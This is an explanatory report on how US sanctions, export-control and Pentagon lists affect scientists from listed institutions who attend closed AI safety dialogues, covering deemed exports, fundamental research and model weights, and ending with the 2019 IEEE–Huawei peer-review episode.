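# Engaging Scientists as Individuals When Their Institutions Are Sanctioned or Listed

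## Scientists, employers and government lists

Governments keep public lists of foreign organisations with which they restrict trade, payments or other dealings, usually on grounds of national security. Several American lists include universities and research laboratories alongside arms makers and shipping firms. Most people who work in those laboratories are not listed themselves. They still submit and review papers and travel to meetings, so journal editors, conference chairs and learned societies have to decide what an employer's listing means for an employee.

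Suppose a professor at a listed laboratory in Beijing is invited to a closed workshop in California on AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Thirty people will attend, and they may publish a short joint statement at the end. The organiser has to print a name badge, decide who pays for the flight, and tell the university's lawyer who is coming. The lawyer, the other guests and a newspaper reporter could disagree about whether the professor attends as an individual or as a representative of the laboratory. Much also depends on which list the laboratory is on, because the lists have very different effects.

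### The Entity List and the SDN list

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Entity List under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of commercial and "dual-use" items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. According to the Bureau's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025), anyone sending specified goods, software or technology to a listed party needs a licence first. The list began in February 1997 as a way to warn exporters about buyers who might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The grounds for listing have since widened to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests.

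A committee of officials from several departments, chaired by Commerce, decides who is added to the list. It needs "reasonable cause to believe" that a party's activities run against US interests or pose a significant risk of doing so, but it does not have to show that the party broke an export rule. Adding a party takes a majority vote and removing one takes a unanimous vote, as the Bureau noted in *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025), its March 2025 announcement of 80 additions. Twelve of the 80 were listed for work on advanced AI, supercomputers and AI chips for Chinese users close to the military industry. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had helped host one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), was added in the same round.

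None of this forbids contact. In its FAQs, the Bureau says that a US company can deal with a listed party but recommends caution, because it treats every such transaction as a "red flag" that calls for extra checks. The EAR do not prohibit buying from a listed party, or wiring it money when the payment is not connected to an unlawful export. The restriction applies to items such as chips, software and technical files. Some entries require a licence for everything under the EAR, while others require one only for certain categories. Where a licence is required, the Bureau usually starts from a presumption of refusal.

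The Entity List affects what the Californian hosts may give the professor far more than whether they may meet. The Bureau extends an employer's licence requirements to its employees, with some differences for people physically in the United States, but published research is not subject to the EAR. A listed university's entry covers a laboratory that is merely a division of it, but a listed laboratory's entry does not normally cover its parent university.

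The US Treasury's sanctions office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), publishes the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list, which applies to the listed parties themselves. Some of these companies and individuals act for governments that the United States has targeted. Others are listed as terrorists or drug traffickers, whatever their country. According to OFAC's *Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) Lists*, a listed party's assets are blocked, and US persons (broadly, American citizens, residents and organisations, and anyone on US soil) are generally banned from dealing with it.

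"Dealing" covers much more than exporting. If the professor's laboratory were on the SDN list, a US organiser would have to ask whether providing a hotel room or waiving a registration fee counted as dealing with the laboratory, even if the topic were harmless. Clearing one list does not clear the other. Some parties are on both, and Commerce also requires export licences for SDNs listed under certain sanctions programmes.

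Both lists can include individuals. Sanctions apply directly to a professor who is personally an SDN. The case is harder when only the employer is listed, because somebody must decide whether to attribute what the professor does or receives to the employer.

### The Pentagon's lists

The Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies" has a more alarming name but much less legal effect on a workshop. Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021 requires the Secretary of Defense to publish the list every year, and it covers companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. The June 2026 update added 65 names, including Alibaba and Baidu, Chinese internet companies that also build large AI models.

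The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives the grounds for listing each company, and some of them are narrower than the label suggests. For Alibaba and Baidu, the Department cites an indirect affiliation with the commission that supervises China's state-owned companies and an affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Under the statute, the tie to the ministry makes a company a contributor to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of developing civilian and military technology together. Neither entry mentions a weapon or an army contract. The same list includes the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, which the Department describes as state-owned and affiliated with the People's Liberation Army.

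A 1260H listing originally had little legal effect. According to WilmerHale's client note *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), the list began as a "name and shame" tool that mainly affected companies' reputations. Congress has since attached purchasing rules to it. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not sign, renew or extend contracts with listed companies, and from 30 June 2027 a further ban will cover many goods and services that include their products. Other provisions penalise contractors that use the listed companies' lobbyists, or restrict federal spending on the companies' biotechnology. All of these rules concern what the government buys and funds. The list does not bar anyone from talking with a listed company's scientists or publishing their work. As far as the list is concerned, a Baidu researcher may attend the workshop and speak, though the organiser may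 still worry about press coverage.

A separate Pentagon list, under Section 1286 of the defence act for fiscal year 2019, covers foreign universities and institutes that it suspects of helping to misappropriate US-funded research. The latest version, published a few weeks after the 1260H update, lists 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. Since fiscal year 2026 the Pentagon has been barred from funding fundamental research that involves collaboration with any of them. The Pentagon's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* warns researchers that collaborating even with an individual affiliated with one of these institutions is a compliance risk, which may count against them when they seek federal money.

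That warning extends directly from the institution to the person. A workshop that involves no joint research and no Pentagon grant appears to fall outside the funding ban. The limits of the warning are less clear, so an American guest with grants to protect might reasonably decide not to attend.

This has already come up in AI dialogues. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing runs a dialogue on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The Pentagon added CISS to its 1286 list in June 2025, according to UC Irvine's notice *Institutions added to the 1286 list* (2025). The talks continued after the listing. CISS's *Research* page reports 14 rounds between October 2019 and August 2026, and its *Events* page reports that CISS members joined further sessions with Brookings in New York that September.

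### Listed and military-linked

A listed institution is one named on a government sanctions or export-control list. The Pentagon's two lists are, strictly speaking, neither kind, but people commonly call the companies and universities on them "listed" too, so the term is of little use to an organiser unless it comes with the name of the list. A military-linked institution is one with documented defence research, funding or control, whether or not it is on a government list.

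Institutions with military links and institutions on government lists overlap, but they are not the same group. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and security risks, reported in 2025 that a national laboratory inside Shanghai Jiao Tong University was involved in hypersonic weapons research, including parts for anti-ship missiles. The Pentagon did not add the university to the 1286 list until the following year, so for a time the evidence of a military link was public but the university was not on that list. Kharon also found that at least five of the university's schools hold licences for "military quality" research and products. That is a good deal of defence work for a civilian university, but it does not show what any particular professor there does.

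The definition of military-linked also covers an American university that takes Pentagon research grants, because those grants are documented defence funding. Anyone who proposes to exclude military-linked institutions from a meeting should probably first check whether the rule would exclude institutions in their own delegation.

### Track II dialogue and personal capacity

The Californian workshop resembles a Track II dialogue. In Track I, governments talk to governments. In Track 1.5, as the United States Institute of Peace uses the term, officials join outside experts in an unofficial capacity. In Track II, academics, former officials and other experts from different countries meet without government participation to discuss a problem that their governments may be unable or unwilling to discuss. A scholar of the practice, writing in Canadian Government Executive, thinks it was a mistake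 to call it "Track II diplomacy", because diplomats represent a state and the participants do not and should not try to. The same article distinguishes Track II from a backchannel, in which participants have instructions from their governments and the talks are official but quiet.

This is why participants are said to attend in a personal capacity, neither representing nor binding an employer or a government. The arrangement protects speakers, who can try out ideas that are nobody's policy. Many meetings add the Chatham House Rule, under which people may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Attending in a personal capacity also protects governments. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, said in the Brookings Institution's *From Geneva* (2026) that such a dialogue lets people explore possible overlaps in policy while governments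 keep "total deniability" about the results.

The Pugwash Conferences have brought together scientists from opposed political systems since 1957. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *Forums and Conferences* page says that, as a basic rule, participants attend as private individuals and don't represent governments or organisations. This matters for a scientist at a listed laboratory, because the rule covers employers as well as states. But British Pugwash (2025) also takes pride in the meetings as a channel for information to the highest levels of government, so Pugwash wants participants who speak only for themselves but can still get a hearing from ministers.

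Specialists call this tension the "autonomy dilemma". Well-connected participants can bring an idea to government but tend to think as officials do, while independent participants think more freely but may be unknown to officials. Dialogues on AI safety face the same problem. IAPS's *International AI Safety Dialogues*, a guide for organisers, concentrates on meetings about catastrophic risks from advanced AI that include participants from at least "US and Chinese institutions", which already identifies the guests by employer. This is hard to avoid, because an organiser who wants someone who knows how a leading Chinese laboratory works will look for someone who works at one. A guest who attends in a personal capacity does not commit the laboratory to anything, but was still invited because of working there.

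### Three separate questions

"The professor or the laboratory?" runs together three questions, and a good answer to one can be useless for the others.

A lawyer can usually tell whether an invitation is lawful by looking at which list is involved, the host's own legal position and what will be exchanged. A talk about published papers raises different legal issues from a demonstration of unreleased source code, and a 1260H listing raises almost none. A controlled file remains controlled even if the invitation is marked "personal capacity".

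Government lists don't show whether an invited scientist can speak independently, which depends on whether they could say something at the workshop that their laboratory's director or a ministry would dislike without being punished later. *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026), from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), discloses that the center carries out research for Chinese ministries, including the Ministry of Foreign Affairs. That is a reason to ask how freely CISS scholars can talk, but it is weak evidence about any one of them, since think tanks in many countries take government commissions. A scholar from an unlisted university could be under tighter control.

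Outsiders, such as journalists or congressional investigators, will see participants in a dialogue as representing an institution, and quite possibly a state, however freely they spoke. Outsiders see the programme and the final statement but rarely hear the discussion. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) ends by listing the members of a "Chinese delegation" and an "American delegation" with their employers and titles. CISS likewise described its members' trip to New York as that of a delegation, "providing insights into China's policy principles and positions".

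A scientist's independence, the legality of hosting them and how the visit looks to others are separate questions. A scientist who is personally on the SDN list might be independent, but a US host would still need a legal basis to buy them dinner. A Baidu engineer's visit can be lawful and still look to a hostile reader like hospitality for a Chinese military company. When IEEE, the engineers' professional association, restricted Huawei employees' part in peer review in 2019, it gave a legal reason, but many scientists took the decision as a judgement on their colleagues. If an organiser leaves a professor's laboratory off the name badge to avoid that kind of reading, others may call it concealment.

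## When the law treats a scientist as part of the employer

Suppose the professor's laboratory in Beijing is on the Entity List. The listing requires the Californian hosts to get an export licence only if the professor counts as part of the laboratory and the hosts give the professor something that the EAR cover. At an ordinary policy workshop, the professor counts as part of the laboratory, but nobody hands over anything that the EAR cover, so the hosts need no licence. Problems can arise with guests whose jobs are hard to classify and sessions that move from policy into engineering.

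### Employees, students and former staff

The rule that employees share their employer's licence requirements comes from the Entity List FAQs of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in an answer about hiring someone who will keep working at a listed university. The answer also covers the university's officers, trustees and people in similar positions. BIS makes no exception for junior staff or for people in fields unrelated to the listing, so on this wording a lecturer in medieval history is in the same position as a professor of rocket propulsion.

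A listed university's entry does not cover its students. BIS reasons that a student is not "an integral part of the university" because, unlike an employee, officer or trustee, a student does not owe it a fiduciary duty, which is a legal obligation to act loyally in the university's interest. Enrolment at a listed university is still a red flag for an American company that wants to take the student on as an intern.

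BIS also lets companies hire people who used to work at a listed university. The former job is another red flag, but the university's licence requirement stops applying to the person when the employment ends, and BIS's answer sets no waiting period. A host would want to confirm that the guest has left. A professor on unpaid leave has not left, and an emeritus professor who still runs a laboratory there may not have either.

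The fiduciary test measures loyalty, which is a poor guide to what somebody knows or could pass on. The university's entry covers the medieval historian but not a doctoral student who spends six days a week in a missile laboratory. That looks backwards if the worry is that American technology will end up in a weapon. In BIS's defence, an exporter can usually find out whether someone is on a university's payroll but can't easily find out what they work on. The red flag also gives the exporter a reason to ask the doctoral student some questions.

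### Joint posts, visiting posts and paid advisers

Many academics are neither clearly employees nor outsiders. The FAQs don't cover joint appointments, visiting posts or advisory work, so a host has to infer the status of people in these roles from what BIS says about employees and students.

Joint appointments are the easiest case because the hiring question involves a person with two employers. BIS still treats that person as the university's employee after the American company has made its offer. A professor with a full-time chair in Singapore and a paid part-time chair at a listed Chinese university therefore comes under the Chinese university's entry, even if the second chair takes up only three weeks a year, since BIS mentions no minimum share of working time.

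For a visiting post, the contract matters more than the title. A visiting professor who draws a salary from the listed university is its employee for as long as the contract runs. An unpaid visitor with a desk, a library card and no duties looks much more like a student. Stipends are less clear, but a cautious lawyer would probably treat a stipend with teaching duties as a job. A scientist who spends a year in California on a listed university's payroll is still that university's employee. Berkeley Lab's *Steps and Considerations for Review of Transactions and Activities*, a guide for staff at the US national laboratory, includes postdoctoral researchers whom a listed institution pays directly among the arrangements that need advance review.

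Paid advisers are the hardest to classify. A consultant who writes one report a year for a listed company is not its employee in the usual sense, and a fee does not by itself create a duty like a trustee's. But an adviser who sits on the company's governing board is probably "in a similar position" to an officer. A member of a scientific advisory board that only makes recommendations falls between these two cases, and the lawyer would want to check the contract, above all for a promise to act in the company's interest.

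BIS's answer about visitors to the United States refers to foreign nationals "employed by or representing" a listed institution. Someone who isn't on the payroll could presumably still come under the entry by attending as the institution's representative, including a student the university has sent to speak for it. The words "personal capacity" on an invitation may therefore have some legal value for a student or an outside adviser, as evidence that the guest represents nobody, but they have none for the professor, who is an employee regardless of how the invitation is worded.

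All of this is inference from a few short FAQ answers, which are guidance, not the regulations themselves. A host with an awkward case can ask BIS for an advisory opinion, preferably well before the workshop.

### Goods, source code and conversation

BIS is less strict about what a listed institution's employee buys while visiting the United States than about what the employee learns there. It doesn't prohibit selling or giving the employee physical goods during the visit, so the hosts can lend the professor a laptop for the week. If the professor takes it home, that is an export and needs whatever licence the laboratory's entry requires. A host who knew of that plan when lending the laptop may also have broken the rules. The licence exceptions that help other travellers are mostly unavailable, because BIS generally bars their use for listed parties.

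Technical information, however, can be exported without anything leaving the room. Under the "deemed export" rule in BIS's *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the EAR, releasing controlled "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export. A conversation can be a release, and so can an inspection of equipment that reveals how it works. The rule doesn't cover object code, the compiled form of a program, which computers run but people can't readily read. The professor may therefore use a finished program at the workshop even when the hosts would need a licence to show its source code on the screen.

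For a deemed export, hosts have to consider the guest's nationality as well as whether the guest's employer is on the Entity List. BIS treats the release of technology to a guest as an export to the guest's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. A Chinese citizen with no connection to a listed institution may therefore need a licence to see technology that the EAR control for China. Based on nationality, a release to a French citizen who teaches at a listed Chinese university is an export to France, but the university's entry still applies to that person as an employee.

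American citizens and permanent residents are not "foreign persons", and Harvard's *FAQs for Program and Event Screening* give the same status to people granted asylum. Showing them technology inside the United States is not an export. Hosts in California can therefore show an unpublished design to an American professor with a joint chair at a listed university without making a deemed export. But if the professor then carries the file to Beijing, that is an actual export to a listed institution, and a host who knew about it beforehand faces legal risk.

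The rules also depend on where the scientist is. If the Beijing professor joins by video, the hosts are exporting information in the ordinary sense, so the lenient treatment of goods handed over on American soil doesn't apply. Moving the workshop to a third country doesn't avoid the rules either, because releasing American technology to a Chinese citizen in Singapore is a "deemed reexport", which can also need a licence.

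The restrictions apply to what the professor receives. BIS has no jurisdiction over imports into the United States, so the hosts don't need its permission to listen. A dialogue in which the listed scientist does most of the talking is legally very easy for the hosts, though the scientist may need to consider Chinese export rules.

BIS's *Export Compliance Resources for Academic Institutions* (August 2024) describes settlements with two universities, both over shipments of biological material. Indiana University had sent genetically modified fruit flies carrying sequences from the poison ricin to laboratories in 16 countries, which led to 42 alleged violations. Princeton had exported animal pathogens without licences on 37 occasions. These cases suggest that a university is more likely to get into trouble over what it ships than over what its scientists discuss, though two cases can't show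 that BIS would ignore an unlicensed conversation.

### Published work, fundamental research and ordinary talk

Much of what scientists tell each other is outside the EAR, so a current employee of a listed laboratory can hear it as freely as anyone else.

Published information is the clearest case. Under Part 734, technology or software is "published" once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. This includes journals that anyone may buy, pages on the open internet, and papers that organisers give out without limit at conferences the interested public can generally attend. The definition also covers a manuscript sent to foreign co-authors, a journal's editors and reviewers, researchers doing fundamental research, or the organisers of an open conference, if the author intends to make it public if it is accepted. After Huawei was listed in 2019, IEEE had to settle on a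 working test for whether a meeting was open.

The Californian workshop probably would not count as open. Only thirty invited people can attend, not the interested public, so revealing a new method there does not publish it. Track II organisers hold closed meetings so that guests will speak candidly, but they give up one of the protections of an open conference. The hosts can still discuss last month's preprint with the professor for as long as they like, because it has already been published.

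Fundamental research is a separate exclusion, often the more useful one for academics. BIS defines it as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Technology from such research is outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it, even if they haven't yet. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, an older set of answers, it doesn't matter whether a journal ever accepts it. A university team can therefore discuss unfinished results with the professor, as long as the team is free to publish them and intends to.

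The rules allow some checks before publication. A sponsor may read a draft to make sure that it doesn't reveal the sponsor's confidential information, and a university may briefly delay a paper to protect a patent. The research loses the exclusion if the researchers accept a real restriction on publishing, and regains it if the restriction later ends. The exclusion also covers only what the research produces. In the Entity List FAQs, BIS says that a company may do fundamental research with a listed university but warns that the data going into the project may still be subject to the EAR. For example, a confidential dataset does not become open because an American company lends it to an open academic project.

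This causes a particular problem for AI safety. Suppose an American team finds a reliable way to make a chatbot explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, and keeps the method secret because somebody might use it. Under Part 734, once researchers or their institution decide to restrict results, any technology in those results becomes subject to the EAR. The team could have posted the method online and then discussed it with the professor without a licence. Most people would call withholding it the responsible choice, but doing so may have made it unlawful to share the details with a colleague at a listed laboratory. The team can still say that the weakness exists and how serious it is, since such a warning explains very little about how to do anything.

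The last and perhaps most important limit is that much conversation is not "technology" at all. DTSA's *Technology Definitions*, a page from the Pentagon's technology security agency, gives the EAR's definition of technology as information necessary for developing, producing, using or maintaining an item, and for a few similar activities. Spoken information can qualify, but information outside the definition is not subject to the EAR, even if it is unpublished.

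A proposal that governments should keep humans in charge of nuclear launch decisions is not necessary for making or running anything, and neither is a view on which AI risks deserve an international agreement. But according to *Export Controlled Technology*, a page from the Stanford-run national laboratory SLAC, "development" covers every stage before serial production, including design research and design analyses. An engineer who says "companies should test models for cyber-attack skills before release" is talking about policy. If the same engineer goes on to explain how an unpublished test generates its attacks, that could well count as technology, and the people in the room may not notice the change.

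Another BIS exclusion covers work on standards, and a dialogue might be able to use it. If the participants are drafting a common standard that they intend to publish, they may release certain low-sensitivity technology and software for that purpose without bringing it under the EAR. The definition of a standard is broad and includes guidelines for products and related processes, so a shared procedure for testing AI models could plausibly fit. A list of general principles probably wouldn't fit, but it also wouldn't need the exclusion.

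### Model weights and unpublished code

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine its output, so whoever has them can run the model. In January 2025 BIS created a classification, 4E091, for the unreleased weights of certain advanced models as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme but left the wording in place, and Part 734 still referred to 4E091 in August 2026. A new rule on computer chips removed the classification when it took effect on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. BIS says in the rule itself, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that it never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule.

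Weights no longer have a control of their own, but an American company still can't treat its unreleased weights as free to share with a listed laboratory. The EAR cover all items in the United States unless an exclusion applies, and anything missing from the detailed control list falls into a residual class called EAR99. Most EAR99 items can be exported to most places without a licence, but Entity List entries that require a licence for everything cover EAR99 items too. It is less clear how to classify unpublished weights than it was while 4E091 existed, but a host would be rash to send them to someone under one of those entries without asking BIS. Weights that a developer has put online for anyone to download should count as published.

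Unpublished source code is simpler. It is software, and the deemed export rule expressly covers it, so showing it to the professor in California may need a licence even if the code does something ordinary. Code that anyone can download is generally outside the EAR, though BIS sets extra conditions for published encryption source code.

Commerce can also impose a requirement on a single company with little warning. On 12 June 2026 it sent the AI developer Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could access two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the company concluded it would have to switch off both models for every customer. Two weeks later Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and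 some trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review of the national security concerns, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a client note, describes the letter as the first time Commerce had treated access to a model as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had said that letting people use software remotely was not an export if they received neither its source code nor any technology. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

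The June order applied to foreigners regardless of employer, so it covered a French academic from an unlisted university as well as a foreign weapons engineer from a listed one. Workshop hosts who plan a live demonstration of a restricted model should ask its developer shortly beforehand whether the government has sent any such letter, because an answer from the previous month may be out of date.

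### Subsidiaries and the Affiliates Rule

A listed company's entry covers the staff of its branch offices, just as a listed university's entry covers the staff of its laboratories. A separately incorporated subsidiary is a different legal person, and BIS has long held that a parent's listing does not automatically apply to it. An engineer at the subsidiary is therefore not an employee of a listed institution, even if the parent owns every share.

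BIS expects exporters to check that the subsidiary really is a separate legal entity and that what they supply isn't going on to the parent. A subsidiary that acts as a front or agent to get the parent something the parent couldn't lawfully receive is probably breaking the law itself. For a workshop host, a warning sign would be an engineer who uses the parent's email address, works in its offices and reports to one of its managers.

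In September 2025 BIS tried to close this gap with the Affiliates Rule. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) summarises the rule, which extends Entity List restrictions to any entity in which listed parties together own at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly. If one listed company owns 30 percent of a start-up and another owns 25 percent, their combined 55 percent brings the start-up under the restrictions, although neither owner controls it alone. The list would not name such a start-up, so the hosts would have to investigate its shareholders.

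The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it on 10 November 2025 as part of an agreement with China. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *White House Announces One Year Suspension of Export Controls Affiliates Rule*, took the suspension to cover affiliates from every country, not only China. BIS estimated that a year without the rule would mean 245 fewer licence applications. The restrictions were due to return on 10 November 2026, but days before then BIS continued the suspension until 10 January 2027 in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

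China's commerce ministry made a matching move on 9 November, extending its own suspension of export controls on 16 American entities by two months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities for two months* (2026) links the extension to the latest round of trade talks. The timing suggests that the Affiliates Rule has become a bargaining chip, and that what happens to it in January will depend more on the talks than on anything BIS learns about subsidiaries.

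Whether the parent's entry applies to a scientist at a majority-owned subsidiary could therefore depend on the date of the workshop. In December 2026 the entry does not apply to the subsidiary. If BIS lets the suspension lapse, it will apply from January, and on BIS's reasoning about employees it will also apply to the subsidiary's engineers. A host planning a spring meeting should find out now who owns the guest's employer.

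### Four guests and three sessions

Suppose the Californian workshop has three sessions. In the first, participants discuss principles for AI policy. In the second, an American team presents results from a paper already online. In the third, the team explains an unpublished technique it has decided to keep confidential, and the details count as technology under the EAR.

Four guests attend in person, all Chinese citizens on temporary visas. One is a professor at a listed university, one is a student there and one used to work there. The fourth works for an unlisted company that the university owns 60 percent of. The university's entry requires a licence for everything subject to the EAR, and none of the guests is personally listed.

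| Guest | Policy principles | Published results | Unpublished technical findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor at the listed university | No licence | No licence | Probably needs a licence because of the employer, and BIS will usually refuse one |
| Student at the listed university | No licence | No licence | The university's entry does not apply, but enrolment is a red flag. Needs a licence if the EAR require one for Chinese citizens |
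| Former employee of the listed university | No licence | No licence | The university's entry no longer applies, but the old job is a red flag. Needs a licence if the EAR require one for Chinese citizens |
| Employee of the unlisted subsidiary | No licence | No licence | Until 10 January 2027, needs a licence only if the EAR require one for Chinese citizens. If the Affiliates Rule then returns, the university's entry will probably apply |

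The employer matters only in the last column, and only because the American team has decided not to publish its findings. If the findings came from fundamental research and the team were free to publish them and intended to, none of the four guests would need a licence for any session. A team that doesn't mind publishing can avoid the question by posting the work online before the session starts.

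If the team won't publish, the hosts can drop the technical session or keep it too general to serve as instructions. They could also lawfully hold it without the professor, but a guest who has flown from Beijing to talk as an individual may mind being left out because of an employer.

The table applies only to the Entity List. An SDN listing would also raise the question of services to the university, even in the session on policy principles.

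### How universities apply the rules

Many hosts are universities, and their own rules may be stricter than the government's. Harvard generally doesn't screen attendees at events held entirely in person on its campus, unless the content is export-controlled. It does screen attendees at online and overseas events, except free public ones that ask for no more than a name and email address. Harvard would therefore screen the Beijing professor for a private video call, but generally not for a private seminar on campus. The distinction has some basis, because the video call sends information abroad.

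When hiring, Harvard sends anyone currently "employed by, or enrolled at" a listed university to the same internal export review, even though BIS distinguishes between employees and students. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* tells research administrators that the fundamental research exclusion does not cover collaborations with listed prohibited or debarred parties. For the Entity List, that is stricter than BIS's guidance to companies, which says that a collaboration limited to fundamental research falls outside the licence requirement. A university may have good reasons for caution, such as its federal grants, but a professor in Florida could easily mistake the university's restriction for a legal one.

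Berkeley Lab's general practice is to decline activities with listed institutions, including visits and guest lectures, though its divisional leaders can approve exceptions. If the export review finds no legal obstacle, the laboratory treats the decision as one about risk. Its suggested interview for visitors covers who is paying, how the visitor knows the host, and whether the visitor has ties to a government or its military. Guest speakers must also supply a written description of the talk. The questions for the laboratory's leaders come from a 2019 report by the JASON group of scientific advisers, and they include one that few compliance forms do, which is what the institution risks by not engaging.

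An organiser who hears that "export control" has blocked an invitation should therefore find out whether the obstacle is a licence requirement or the university's own policy. The organiser can raise a university policy with a dean, but BIS handles licence requirements.

### Rules that follow a person's record

The Entity List applies to people through their current employment, so the employer's entry no longer applies to someone who resigns. Immigration rules can last longer. Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed in May 2020, bars certain Chinese citizens from entering the United States on student or exchange visas for graduate study or research. It applies to people with current or past ties to an institution that supports China's military-civil fusion strategy, and having once studied there counts the same as working there now.

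The proclamation therefore treats the student and the former employee very differently from the way the Entity List does. The university's entry covers neither of them, but if the university supports military-civil fusion, either could be refused a visa for a research stay at Stanford. Having left the university would not help the former employee. The proclamation names no institutions, so a scientist may not know in advance whether an old degree counts. It doesn't cover ordinary business visas, such as one for a three-day workshop. It lasts until a president ends it, so hosts planning a longer stay should check with an immigration lawyer that it is still in force.

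Canada applies its rule through research funding. The government publishes a list of Named Research Organizations, which it considers the highest risk to national security because of their military or state security connections. According to a BIS summary for American universities, researchers on a federally funded project that advances a sensitive technology must end their affiliations with listed organisations, and stop taking money or in-kind support from them, to continue with the grant.

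"Affiliation" is a much broader term than "employee". An unpaid visiting title at a listed university probably leaves a scientist outside the Entity List, but it could keep the same scientist off a Canadian grant. Unlike Proclamation 10043, the Canadian rule as BIS describes it lets researchers fix the problem by ending the affiliation. The rule is a condition on funded research in sensitive fields, so it doesn't by itself stop anyone from attending a meeting. A Canadian professor with such a grant could talk with the Beijing professor throughout the workshop, but would have to turn down a visiting chair.

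## IEEE and Huawei's employees in 2019

IEEE is a New York-based association of engineers with more than 422,000 members in over 160 countries. Volunteers help edit and review its around 200 journals and other technical series, and in 2019 some of them worked for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. When BIS put Huawei on the Entity List that May, IEEE had to work out within days what these volunteers could still do. It barred them from peer review, then let them return eleven days later.

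According to IEEE's documents, the association reversed course after concluding that the EAR don't cover manuscripts under review. It still treated Huawei's employees as part of Huawei for nearly everything the EAR do cover, so the reversal was not a general decision to treat scientists as separate from their employers.

### From the listing to the reversal

BIS listed Huawei and 68 of its non-US affiliates on 16 May 2019. Three days later, the IEEE Standards Association responded in its *Statement on Participation of BIS Entity List Entity or Individual* that listed companies and their staff could still attend its public meetings, propose technology and vote. It could easily allow this because anyone who pays the fee can attend those meetings, so technology presented there counts as published.

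On 22 May IEEE issued a statement about the rest of its work. It used the term "Listed Person" for both Huawei and its employees. Listed Persons could remain members, attend open conferences and submit papers, but they could not order an IEEE coffee mug from the United States or see anybody else's submission until IEEE had accepted it for publication. IEEE volunteers could correct a Huawei author's grammar before acceptance but could give "substantive technical comments" only afterwards. Read literally, that would have stopped a reviewer from telling a Huawei author what was wrong with a paper while the author could still fix it.

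IEEE followed with FAQs on 24 May, which kept the bar on reviewing. A Huawei employee could stay on as a journal's editor-in-chief, but someone else had to receive the submissions. The employee could comment on a paper only after IEEE had accepted it, and whether to accept a paper is the main question for a reviewer.

The restriction became public on 29 May, when screenshots of IEEE emails spread on Weibo, the Chinese social media site. One email told chief editors that IEEE "cannot use colleagues from Huawei as reviewers or Editors", according to Sixth Tone's *Chinese Scholars Protest as Trade Tensions Spill Into Academia* (2019). *Science without borders* (Guo and Pan, 2019) reported that an attached FAQ let Huawei staff stay on editorial boards but barred them from handling papers until the company came off the list. IEEE confirmed the restriction in a public statement, saying that US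 rules limited what Huawei companies "and their employees" could do in activities "not generally open to the public", including parts of peer review.

Zhang Haixia, a professor at Peking University, wrote to IEEE's president-elect, Toshio Fukuda, that she was "shocked" and would give up her editorial posts until IEEE reversed its decision. Zhou Zhihua, who headed Nanjing University's school of artificial intelligence, protested too. Fukuda told a Chinese newspaper that he had not known how IEEE reached the decision, which he said violated the academic community's fundamental values.

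On 30 May the China Computer Federation, the country's main association of computer scientists, suspended cooperation with IEEE's Communications Society. The federation called the suspension temporary, according to Zhao (2019) in *China's Leading Computer Science Research Group Tells Members to Stay Away*. But the South China Morning Post's *China computer research body cuts ties with IEEE in protest* reported that the federation urged its more than 50,000 members to stop submitting papers to the society's journals and conferences and to stop reviewing for them. After excluding one company's staff, IEEE risked losing reviewers from universities all over China.

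IEEE lifted the restriction on Sunday 2 June. In *A message from the IEEE President*, sent to members that day, Moura (2019) explained that IEEE had acted quickly to protect volunteers from penalties and had meanwhile asked the US government how far the controls applied. The Commerce Department's answer allowed IEEE to remove the limits on editors and reviewers. Ten Chinese professional societies published a joint letter against IEEE the same day, so it is hard to tell how much the protests mattered. They may have made IEEE press harder for an answer, but they can't have changed the regulation in four days.

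### The two sets of FAQs

Neither Moura's letter nor IEEE's public announcement quotes what the Commerce Department told IEEE. The best guide to the reasoning is IEEE's second set of FAQs, which replaced the first on 2 June. They introduced the term "LP Employee" for anyone who works for a listed party or receives funding directly from one.

| May a Huawei employee... | FAQs of 24 May | FAQs of 2 June |
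|---|---|---|
| attend an open technical meeting? | Yes | Yes |
| review a paper before IEEE accepts it? | No | Yes, because reviewing falls within the exclusion for published information |
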